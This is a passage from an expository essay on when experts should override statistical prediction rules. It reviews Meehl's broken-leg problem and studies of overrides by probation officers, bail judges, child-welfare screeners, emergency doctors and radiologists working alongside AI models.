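With 50 real exceptions instead of 10, the same judge does well by overriding. Overriding also does little harm when the rule is poor, because a false alarm then often replaces a wrong prediction with a right one. A false alarm does much more harm when the rule is right 90% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the judge's false alarms are no more common where the rule is wrong than where it is right. But when a skilled judge flags a case that is not a real exception, the rule might still be less reliable there than usual. If the rule were right in only 59% of the falsely flagged cases, overriding every flag would do as well as overriding none. Someone would have to measure that percentage for the judge in question.

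One kind of mistake may also do more harm than the other. If missing a real exception does nearly three times as much harm as any other wrong prediction, the 9 successes make up for the 25 losses. A hospital might reasonably accept many unnecessary overrides to catch a rare, deadly drug reaction.

The judge can easily overrate these overrides. About 21 of them turn out right (the 9 real exceptions and 12 lucky false alarms), and the judge can remember each one as a case where overriding the rule prevented an error. Grove and Meehl think clinicians make this mistake when they dwell on the errors they could have prevented and forget the new errors that the same policy would cause.

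### The prisoner who has died

Bishop and Trout accept the obvious objection that a policy of ignoring exceptions would be absurd to follow in plain cases. A psychologist they knew had devised a rule to predict whether people convicted of sexually abusing children would offend again. Asked about broken-leg cases, he said that one should always correct the rule if it gives a dead person any chance of reoffending.

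But a policy can treat some flags differently. Suppose the judge in the example acts only on facts that anyone can check and whose effect nobody disputes. The judge might then catch only 4 of the 10 real exceptions, but with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would raise only about one false alarm, which loses half a correct prediction on average. This policy yields a net gain of 3.5 correct predictions, which is better than never overriding and much better than overriding on every flag.

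Evidence that people are overconfident also counts less against overriding a rule when the question is very easy, such as whether a dead man will commit another crime. Bishop and Trout report that overconfidence disappears or reverses on very easy questions.

The reference class problem also applies to overrides, because the same override can belong to more than one policy. A board member might describe her decision as "overriding on a hunch" or as "overriding because a prisoner has lost the friends who led him into crime", and the two policies may have different success rates. The choice of description doesn't matter in the case of the dead prisoner, because the override is right under any sensible description.

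Bishop and Trout advise people to resist overriding a statistical rule "well beyond what intuitively seems reasonable". Their main exception is for experts with a theory that has already predicted well. Their example is a rule that uses a patient's age, a blood test, a biopsy score and a scan to estimate how far a prostate cancer has spread. Doctors understand why three of these four help, so they may recognise a patient for whom one of them is misleading. Even then, Bishop and Trout expect the doctors' advantage to be temporary, because researchers can usually build the extra knowledge into a better rule.

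The exception seldom applies to rules that work for unknown reasons. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide combines twelve facts about an offender, such as age at the offence and trouble at elementary school, and nobody has a well-tested theory of what most of them contribute. Its developers worked mainly with violent psychiatric patients in Canada. Bishop and Trout knew of no test of the guide on violent criminals in India, but they think people should use it there if there is no time to test it first. It may well be less accurate there, but the alternative is unaided judgment, which nobody has tested on that group either.

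This is a good reply to someone who rejects the rule only because the setting is new. It is weaker if the person can name a relevant difference, such as police records that leave out most earlier offences. For important problems, Bishop and Trout recommend comparing the rule with experts in the new setting before relying on either.

They also worry that a justified override may weaken the habit of following the rule, so they advise people to return to the rule for the next case. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it. Someone who corrects the forecast for a prisoner who has died seems unlikely to start trusting hunches about other prisoners as a result.

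### An argument from the overall results

The false-alarm sum shows that overrides can fail, but its numbers are invented. Grove and Meehl try to show from the published comparisons that they usually do fail. Their argument is easiest to follow for yes-or-no predictions:

1. Every case is either one in which the expert and the rule agree or one in which they disagree.
2. Where they agree, they are right equally often.
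3. If the expert were right more often than the rule where they disagree, the expert would therefore be more accurate overall.
4. The studies show that experts are not more accurate overall.
5. So where they disagree, the expert is not right more often than the rule.

The reasoning is valid because, when there are only two possible answers, either the expert or the rule is right in each disagreement, but not both. Any difference in their overall accuracy must therefore come from the disagreements. If they disagree in 200 of 1,000 cases and the expert is right in 90 of those, the rule is right in the other 110 and gets 20 more cases right overall.

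Grove and Meehl go slightly further and conclude that experts' broken-leg overrides "tend to be incorrect". This does not follow for the many studies that ended in a near tie. If the expert and the rule are equally accurate overall, the expert was right in exactly half of their disagreements. A study can also be counted as a tie when the expert was right more often than the rule. An expert who disagrees with the rule in a fifth of cases and is right in 57.5% of those cases is only three percentage points more accurate overall, and the meta-analysis counted a gap of that size as a tie.

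The bigger difficulty, as Grove and Meehl themselves point out, is that the argument lumps all disagreements together. An expert may disagree with a rule without noticing anything special about the case, by giving the same facts worse weights or by weighing them differently from one day to the next. Grove and Meehl suspect that most disagreements may be of this kind.

A study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, which Bishop and Trout describe, shows how much inconsistency can matter. Goldberg asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. For each psychologist he fitted a formula to imitate that person's judgments, without using the patients' true diagnoses. Of the 29 formulas, 26 were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. One early explanation was that psychologists tire and lose concentration, while a formula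 applies their weights consistently. But later research found that formulas with random weights also beat experts, as long as each fact counted in the right direction, so the psychologists' weights can't fully explain the formulas' success.

Ordinary disagreements could therefore swamp a smaller number of good overrides. Suppose that an expert and a rule disagree in 200 cases, of which 20 are real exceptions. The expert is right in 18 of those 20 but in only 72 of the other 180. Depending on which disagreements the expert acts on, the results are:

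| Policy in the 200 disagreements | Right among 20 real exceptions | Right among 180 others | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the expert | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Always follow the rule | 2 | 108 | 110 |
| Follow the expert only in real exceptions | 18 | 108 | 126 |
| Follow the expert except in real exceptions | 2 | 72 | 74 |

A study that reported only the totals would show the expert losing to the rule, 90 to 110. But an expert who overrode the rule only in the 20 real exceptions would beat it by 16 cases. So Premise 4 can be true of an expert whose broken-leg overrides are excellent.

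The last row shows a danger that Grove and Meehl noticed. Suppose a hospital persuades its psychiatrists to stop making exceptions for special facts but lets them keep weighing the ordinary facts in their heads. Their total would fall from 90 to 74, because they would give up their best disagreements with the rule and keep their worst. The advice to override rarely is safe only for people who otherwise follow the rule.

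The expert doesn't need to pick out the 20 exceptions perfectly. In the other 180 cases the expert is right 40% of the time and the rule 60%, so each override there loses a fifth of a correct prediction on average. The expert could override the rule in 80 of these cases, as well as in the 20 exceptions, before the gain of 16 correct predictions disappeared. This leaves far more room for error than in the false-alarm calculation, because the rule is less accurate in these disputed cases.

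Grove and Meehl suggest that clinicians may occasionally be able to improve on a rule by overriding it in clear-cut cases, provided they set a high threshold for doing so. In 1996 they called this a very important research question and knew of no study that addressed it. Bishop and Trout cite three earlier studies in which experts who saw a rule's predictions did no better than the rule. Grove and Meehl cite two of those studies in the same article, so they evidently did not think those two settled whether clear-cut overrides improve on the rule.

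### Does scoring by averages rig the contest?

Recht explains more generally why rules win. He proves that for any score the judges choose, the best prediction depends only on that score and the recorded data. The earlier calculation with the Brier score is one example.

Let *S*(*p*, *y*) be the score for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*, with lower scores better. As before, everyone with the same recorded facts *x* gets the same prediction, and the outcome happens for a share *q* of them. The group's average score is:

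*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0)

The overall average is the sum of these group scores, each weighted by the size of its group, and depends on nothing else about the individuals. A forecaster gets the best overall score by choosing, for each group, the *p* that makes the expression smallest given that group's *q*.

The score can also measure the harm from each kind of error. Suppose a hospital considers a suicide it could have prevented 20 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. It should then admit every patient from a group in which more than one in 21 would otherwise die. The doctors only decide how bad each error is and record the facts. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of metric determines the best decision, and he bases his charge that the contest is rigged on it.

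The proof doesn't cover the broken leg because the broken leg is a fact outside *x*. It divides professors with the same record into two groups. The best separate predictions for the two groups can't score worse than the best shared prediction, because the researcher could always use the shared prediction for both. This is the same step as in Good's theorem, and it now favours the person with the extra fact.

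Recht's setup handles this by giving the rule any information the clinician has. The cast would become part of *x*, and the rule would again be unbeatable. In practice, the rule's builders have no figures for cinema-goers in hip casts, so on Friday evening the researcher still knows something the rule can't use.

The charge of rigging is only partly right. Scoring by averages does not by itself favour rules, because a clinician who used extra facts correctly would also score better on average. The rule's guaranteed advantage comes from limiting both sides to the same data, so Recht's proof can't explain why experts so rarely won even when they had extra information.

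However, averages make rare exceptions hard to see. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 professors go to the cinema on a given Friday, and that one of the 100 who stay at home has a broken leg. A forecaster who gives everyone a probability of .90 has an average Brier score of .0900. A second forecaster, who knows about the leg, gives that professor a probability of zero and everyone else .90, for an average of .0892. The forecast for the injured professor has gone from badly wrong to exactly right, but the average has changed so little that researchers could easily record a tie.

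Meehl's own proposal avoids this problem. He wanted someone to count how often clinicians are right when they say a patient differs from those in the table. As Recht points out, this is still an average, but it covers only the cases in which the expert claims to know better. If the expert in the 200 disagreements had claimed an exception only in the real exceptions, the count would show 18 correct overrides out of 20.

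## How often do professionals' overrides improve on the rule?

To make Meehl's count, researchers need professionals who know the rule's prediction, can depart from it, and leave a record of when they did. Older comparisons between experts and rules seldom meet all three conditions, so Grove and Meehl could point to no such study in 1996. Since then, researchers have studied overrides in probation offices, bail courts and hiring. In most of these studies the overrides made predictions worse, and in the rest they brought no clear improvement.

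### Experts with the rule in hand

The early evidence comes from experiments. Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* analyzed the judgments of 29 psychologists who had read 861 profiles from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire about symptoms, habits and attitudes. A simple rule correctly classified 70% of the profiles as neurotic or psychotic, while the best psychologist classified 67% correctly. In a later experiment, Goldberg gave his judges the rule and let them depart from it, and none of them matched its accuracy.

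Leli and Filskov found much the same in 1984 when clinicians used test results to detect brain damage. Their rule was right in 83% of cases. Two groups of clinicians who also saw the rule's answer were right in 68% and 75%, so both would have done better by copying it. Suppose the better group overrode the rule in 20 of every 100 yes-or-no diagnoses. To end up eight points behind, they must have been right in only 6 of those 20.

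Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe an experiment that Dawes and two colleagues modelled on Goldberg's. Participants picked the winners of a baseball award from past candidates. The researchers told them, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged fewer than 14, and the knowledgeable group did worse. They may have remembered some of the winners, but they reported using the rule less often.

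To explain such results, Dawes and colleagues divide an expert's judgments into three parts. The first adds up the recorded facts, as a simple formula would. The second is random inconsistency. The third is consistent but fits no additive formula, and it should include the expert's intuition about how the facts combine. Dawes and colleagues report that studies consistently find only the first part to be related to the outcome. An expert who departs from a good additive rule is therefore often acting on the parts of her judgment that don't predict the outcome.

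This explanation is most convincing when the expert has only the facts that the rule uses. Goldberg's psychologists saw only a test profile, so they could not learn of anything like a broken leg. A fairer test of overrides needs people with private information, meaning facts they know that bear on the outcome but are not included in the rule. Probation officers have plenty of it, because they meet the people they supervise and investigate their lives.

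### Probation officers who change the risk level

In the US federal system, a probation officer scores each person on 15 facts, and the total, from 0 to 18 points, determines which of four risk levels the person is assigned. The officer may then override the level. Overrides should be rare under judicial policy, and a supervisor has to approve each one. The officer must also justify discretionary overrides in detail.

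*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) studied 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the risk level for 10.6% of them and nearly always raised it. About half of the overrides followed standing policies, mostly for people convicted of sex offences, and the rest were the officers' own decisions. The adjusted levels predicted new arrests less well than the original levels.

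Within two years, police had arrested 15.0% of the people with discretionary overrides, compared with 18.9% of the whole sample. This alone doesn't prove the officers wrong, because those people had lower scores to begin with. In 2016, Cohen and two other colleagues had made a better comparison, using 58,524 assessments to compare people with overrides to people who had the same original level and no override. The two groups reoffended at about the same rate, so the officers' reasons for changing people's levels had almost no predictive value.

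When officers move people to a higher risk level even though they are no riskier than their scores suggest, the levels become less informative, because these people are mixed with riskier ones. If 100 people at the high level reoffend at a rate of 50%, and officers add 50 people from a level where the rate is 30%, the rate at the high level drops to about 43%.

The Canadian researchers Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) studied overrides of the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a scale that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime. According to Cohen and colleagues, the study's cohort contained 1,905 people convicted of sex crimes and 24,245 convicted of other crimes. Assessors overrode the scale for 35.1% of those convicted of sex crimes and 15.1% of the others. Across both groups, they raised the risk level for 14.9% of people and lowered it for 1.6%. The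 overrides reduced accuracy for every measure of reoffending.

The scale didn't obviously need correcting for sex offenders. Its accuracy for predicting any new offence by them was .77, which means that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In Wormith and colleagues' sample, 44.1% of the sex offenders committed some new offence, but only 3.73% committed a new sexual one. An officer who raises a sex offender's risk level probably fears a new sexual offence, and the gravity of the possible harm may be a good reason to supervise the offender more closely. But that is a judgment about how bad a mistake would be, and if the officer records it as a higher risk level, the level no longer measures how likely the person is to reoffend.

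Guay and Parent's *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (2018) examined 3,646 people assessed with the same scale. Evaluators changed the risk level for 237 of them (6.5%), lowering it for 144 and raising it for 93. Cohen and colleagues report that, for these 237 people, the final levels distinguished reoffenders from the rest less well than the original levels had. This is close to the count Meehl wanted, but the group is small. Guay and Parent also found that raising the level had different results from lowering it, so a combined figure may hide the difference.

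Three studies of young offenders used similar scales. Schmidt and colleagues (2016) studied offenders in Canada and McCafferty (2015) studied offenders in Ohio. Cohen and colleagues summarise both studies. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) covered young people in a metropolitan region of Québec.

| Study | People assessed | Overrides | Effect on prediction |
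|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 259,571 | 10.6%, nearly all upward | Worse |
| Wormith and colleagues | 26,150 | About 16.5%, mostly upward | Worse |
| Guay and Parent | 3,646 | 6.5%, more often downward | Worse among those with overrides |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 388 young people | 74% for sex offences and 41.6% for others, all upward | Worse |
| McCafferty | 11,008 young people | 7% | Slightly worse, not significantly |
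| Parent and colleagues | 597 young people | 32.5%, mostly upward | No improvement |

A probation officer might object that a higher level brings closer supervision, which may prevent the crime he expected and make his correct prediction look like a false alarm. Dawes and colleagues discuss the same objection for psychiatric wards, where staff take precautions with patients they consider dangerous. They reply that critics have to invent a new explanation for every study and offer no data to support it.

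The objection that closer supervision may have prevented some crimes carries more weight when officers nearly always raise the level, because we can't tell from the records whether supervision prevented a crime or the person was never going to commit one. But if the overrides in the federal data from 2016 were correct, closer supervision must have reduced reoffending by just enough to bring people with overrides back to the usual rate for their original level. That is possible, but it would be quite a coincidence.

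### Bail judges and the defendants nobody observed

Bail decisions are harder to score. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and a jailed defendant can't miss a court date or commit a new crime outside. If a judge detains someone the rule would have released, nobody finds out whether the judge was right.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided this problem in a study of 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with a recommendation to release or detain the defendant and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The report also contained private information, such as a full description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and any warnings from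 the officer who had prepared it. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, which was 18% of all recommendations.

A judge might override the algorithm because she prefers to release more people, or fewer, even if she agrees with it about which defendants are riskier. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 85% of defendants, they compare her results with those expected if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. If misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) is more common among the people she released, she has ranked the defendants less well than the algorithm.

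The trouble is that judges detained some of the people in that lowest-scoring 85%. Angelova and colleagues filled the gap by using the way the court assigned cases. Which judge a defendant got depended on the rota and was close to random for people arrested at the same time and place, so the judges faced similar defendants but released different shares of them. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take all defendants with scores up to some cut-off. For each judge, plot the share of them she released against the misconduct rate among those she released.
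2. Fit a line through the judges' points and read it off at a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if judges had released everyone in the group.
3. Repeat this for other cut-offs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate the judges used.

The line reaches 14.7% at full release for all defendants together and 13.8% for those recommended for release. At the lower cut-offs, at least one judge usually released everybody, so the line doesn't have to extend far beyond the data.

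After allowing for chance variation, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges would have had less misconduct if they had chosen at random whom to release.

The overall figures help to explain that last result. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those went on to misconduct, although the estimated rate for all defendants was only 14.7%. Together, these figures imply that about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. The 14.7% estimate is uncertain enough that the true share of detained defendants could be as high as about 20%, so we can't conclude that the judges jailed the safer people. But they clearly had little success in identifying the riskier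 ones.

The 90% estimate relies heavily on the fitted lines. Without the near-random assignment, the same data would be consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse. Angelova and colleagues also used a more cautious method, extending each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assuming the best and worst possible outcomes for everyone else. At least 87% of judges still did worse. Different priorities don't explain the result either. Some judges may care much more about violence than about missed court dates, but the findings were similar when the researchers counted only arrests for violent crimes. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse.

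These judges had less opportunity to notice a broken leg than one might expect. They generally decided from the report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The result is therefore strong evidence about overrides made quickly from paperwork, but weaker evidence about overrides by a professional who knows the person well.

### What sets the better judges apart

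Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify which judges belonged to the 10%. They instead divided the judges into those with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm and all the others, whom they call high-skill. The high-skill group is broader than the 10% because it also includes judges whose results are uncertain.

The high-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. The two groups also had similar politics and years of experience. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Skill seemed to last, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

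The high-skill and low-skill judges seem to differ in how they used private information. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built models, much like Goldberg's formulas, that predicted each group's release decisions from the facts the algorithm used. They then estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the models had made the decisions. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so their use of other facts helped. The low-skill judges did worse than their model, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had done.

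Low-skill judges were especially reluctant to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing than high-skill judges to release people despite warnings in the report that did predict misconduct. In a survey, high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while low-skill judges put more on demographic facts such as race. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which seems right for a study of one court and 62 judges.

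### Hiring, medicine and work with AI systems

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied managers who could overrule a job test. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, managers who did so more often ended up with worse hires. The comparison is between managers, so some of their individual exceptions may still have been sound. In the bail study, by contrast, the judges who overrode most often did not clearly do worse than the others. Limiting the number of overrides might therefore help in one workplace but do little in another where the problem is which cases people choose to override.

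Angelova and colleagues cite work by Abaluck and colleagues (2021) on the treatment of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines had no basis in measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. A doctor using a treatment guideline must also decide whether the patient is an exception, although a guideline is not quite a prediction.

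Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) covered a much wider range of tasks in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with an AI system. On average, the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person alone was better than the system, and to hurt when the system alone was better. A combination can improve on the unaided person and still do worse than the better of the two, but this is the right comparison for overrides, because an organisation that already has the more accurate rule could simply follow it.

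### Why people see too many exceptions

Bishop and Trout's explanations (overconfidence, a talent for inventing causes, and outcomes nobody sees) all apply to the people in these studies. But even when the outcome is available, few professionals look it up. Dawes and colleagues ask how many clinical psychologists check their diagnoses against their clients' lives years later, and how many of those keep careful records. Without a record, people tend to remember having predicted whatever happened. A therapist who had mixed feelings about Jones may recall, after he drops out, that she knew he would, and so remember a successful exception she never predicted.

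Explaining an outcome also feels much like being able to predict it. When a parolee returns to crime, his officer may learn that he met an old friend in his first week out, and the meeting will look like the cause. Dawes and colleagues point out that someone who works backward from an outcome in this way overlooks the people who had the same experience and stayed out of trouble. The next parolee with an old friend nearby may then seem a clear exception to the rule.

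A single dramatic case can have the same effect. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the low-skill judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. The judges had learned almost nothing about the defendants who came next, and usually a different judge had released the person who was rearrested.

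Fear of blame may also influence which way people override. The federal probation officers nearly always raised the risk level, and an officer who lowers it risks more blame if the person commits a serious crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) provides some support for this. Judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and went back to normal shortly afterwards. Public attention made these judges override less often, but misconduct rates changed little, so their decisions did not become noticeably more accurate.

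People can also mistake a common strength for a rare one because they check for it only in the case in front of them. In the 1970s Dawes helped to introduce a cut-off, based on grades and test scores, for applicants to the psychology graduate programme at the University of Oregon. He told the admissions committee that they would see only applicants who passed, but he also included applicants below the cut-off who seemed to have some special strength. His colleagues did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have any chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with a particular strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength. Someone who had read only one of the files from below the cut-off might well have thought the applicant's strength was a reason to override it. The committee's ratings don't show how the rejected applicants would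 have done as students.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) identified a further cause. People lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Participants in their experiments chose between an algorithm's estimate and either their own or another participant's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) explain in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants who had seen the algorithm err were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average. Participants were more forgiving of human mistakes.

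Logg and colleagues found that people often trust algorithms, although many readers took Dietvorst's experiments to mean that people generally distrust them. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and could then revise their guess after receiving the advice "163 pounds" (the true weight was 164). People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. People also preferred algorithmic advice when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction, though researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the results expected the opposite. Even in Dietvorst's experiments, participants who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes chose it more often than the human estimate.

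The two sets of findings are compatible, and a working professional is usually like the people who have seen the algorithm fail. A rule that is right 75% of the time has only about a 6% chance of getting through ten cases without a mistake, so a parole board or a clinic will see it fail within days.

Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, as they do when considering an override. Professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

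## Where have people beaten the rule, and what did they know?

About one in ten of the bail judges seems to have improved on the algorithm by overriding it, so some professionals do know things a rule misses. Researchers had an unusual chance to test for such knowledge because of a fault in county software.

### A risk score that was sometimes wrong

In August 2016, workers on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began to see a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether a call needed an investigation. A program calculates the score from county records on the children and adults involved, such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home is high enough, the program marks the call as a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

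Some of the scores were wrong because a fault in the database queries made the program read some entries as zero, so a family with a long history could look like a family with none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the scores on the screen. Their data cover 11,802 calls in which workers had a choice.

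A worker who relies only on the displayed score will treat two calls showing 13 alike, even if the correct score for one is 18. If workers investigate the underrated call more often, they must be using other information. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Among calls that should have been mandatory, they investigated about the same share regardless of the displayed score, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

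Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that the program mistakenly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all the calls it marked as mandatory, including the mistaken ones. Below the highest scores, they treated overrated calls much like correctly rated ones.

The workers had information that the faulty score lacked, because they heard the caller's account and could open the county records that the program had misread. They had also learned to read those records before the score existed, which De-Arteaga and colleagues think may have helped. Workers who start out with the score might not develop the same skill.

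The county's program had terms for a family's history but received the wrong values, so this differs from a broken-leg case. The study shows that people can notice when a rule has been given bad data. It does not test whether they could improve on a correctly calculated score.

Among the families visited in the band from 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the correct score was a better guide than the displayed one and that the workers were right to move towards it. But nobody visited the families whose calls the workers closed, and we can't tell how many of those children later came to harm. The decision to open a case is also another official's judgment rather than a direct measure of abuse.

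### Telling apart cases that look the same to the rule

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for whether an expert uses information that the rule lacks. The test needs only past cases, with the facts available to the rule, the expert's predictions and the outcomes. It compares pairs of cases with identical recorded facts, which any rule based only on those facts must treat alike. If the expert's judgment still predicts which of the two will turn out badly, she is using something that is not in the record.

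To measure this, they swap the expert's two predictions and see whether she would have made more or fewer mistakes. Suppose a doctor decides whether to admit patients with internal bleeding, and patients A and B in each pair have the same record.

| Who needed hospital care? | Whom did the doctor admit? | Effect of swapping the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A only | A only | Two more mistakes |
| A only | Both | None |
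| Neither | A only | None |
| A only | B only | Two fewer mistakes |

Only the first and last pairs are informative. If the doctor has no private information, each informative pair is equally likely to be either kind, like the toss of a fair coin. Suppose that 100 pairs include six informative ones and she got five right. A coin would do at least that well 11% of the time, so she might have been lucky. If 1,000 pairs include 44 informative ones and she got 42 right, the probability that a coin would do at least that well is less than one in ten billion.

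Both sets of numbers come from a real study, in which Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel. (For the smaller set they report a probability of about 6%, because their method counts only half of the results that tie with the doctors'.) The rule was the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which combines nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has fainted, into a total from 0 to 23. Guidelines say that patients with a score of 0 or 1 can safely go home.

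The researchers treated a decision to admit as a prediction of a bad outcome. A patient had a bad outcome if he needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Decisions that were right | Patients with bad outcomes who were admitted | Other patients who were sent home |
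|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone with a score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors would have lost a contest of the kind Meehl reviewed, because they admitted far more patients than necessary. This was partly a sensible precaution, since sending home someone with a dangerous bleed is much worse than wasting a bed. Yet the 42 pairs out of 44 are strong evidence that the doctors knew something not included in the nine facts.

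That knowledge affected only a small share of their decisions. In the other 956 pairs, swapping the decisions made no difference, often because the doctors had admitted both patients. Their decisions to send someone home were much more informative than their decisions to admit. The rates in the table imply that roughly 3% of the patients they sent home and about 48% of those they admitted had a bad outcome, compared with 42% of all patients.

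The researchers' definition of a bad outcome may make the doctors look slightly better than they were. An urgent procedure counts as a bad outcome for an admitted patient, but a patient who goes home is counted as having one only if he dies or comes back. If a patient would have had the procedure in hospital but recovers at home, the doctor who sent him home looks right. Alur and colleagues point out that they could see who returned and that a different specialist usually decides on the procedure, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

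The test also can't show what the doctors knew. They may have known, for example, that a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score has no term for blood thinners, and the records of someone who rarely sees a doctor may not list them, but a doctor in the emergency room can ask.

Finding out which patients most need a doctor's opinion is even harder. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the same patients into 669 groups with identical facts, but most groups had only a handful of people. They then grouped patients by total score instead. The doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes at most scores, including those from 6 to 11, where the rule would admit everyone. This is weaker evidence that the doctors had private information, because patients with the same total can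 differ on the nine facts, and a doctor might do better than the total just by giving those facts better weights.

### Extra facts or a better eye

An expert can also add something without knowing any extra facts. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight AI models on 500 chest X-rays, and both had only the images. On average, the radiologists were no better than the models at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung.

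No two X-rays are identical, so the researchers grouped images that the models could not tell apart. In one group of 148, all eight models reported a collapsed lung every time. Each radiologist correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients in this group who did not have a collapsed lung. The radiologists had seen the same images as the models, so they must have read them differently.

However, the radiologists also cleared some patients who did have a collapsed lung. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had one, so the models were right 106 times by always saying yes. The radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. Alur and colleagues rate the radiologists higher because they use a measure of correlation, on which anyone who always gives the same answer scores zero. The radiologists' opinions contained information that the models' answers lacked, but replacing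 the models' answers with a radiologist's would have added one correct diagnosis at best, and with one of the three radiologists it would have lost nine.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) directly measured the value of extra facts. They had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Sometimes a radiologist saw only the X-ray, and sometimes also an AI model's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. The researchers measured how far each radiologist's stated probability was from the verdict of five experienced chest specialists.

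The clinical history reduced this gap by 4%. It could help a doctor interpret the image. A cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is a likely explanation, but without a cough the doctor should take cancer more seriously. The specialists had also read the history, so some of the improvement may only mean that people who read the same notes tend to agree.

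The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing the predictions shrank the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%. This made the radiologists more accurate when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero, but less accurate when its probability was intermediate. The predictions also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been uncertain, but reduced the accuracy of those who would have been confident that the patient did not have the condition.

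Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which would have done no harm by itself, because moving part of the way towards a better estimate is still an improvement. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same X-ray.

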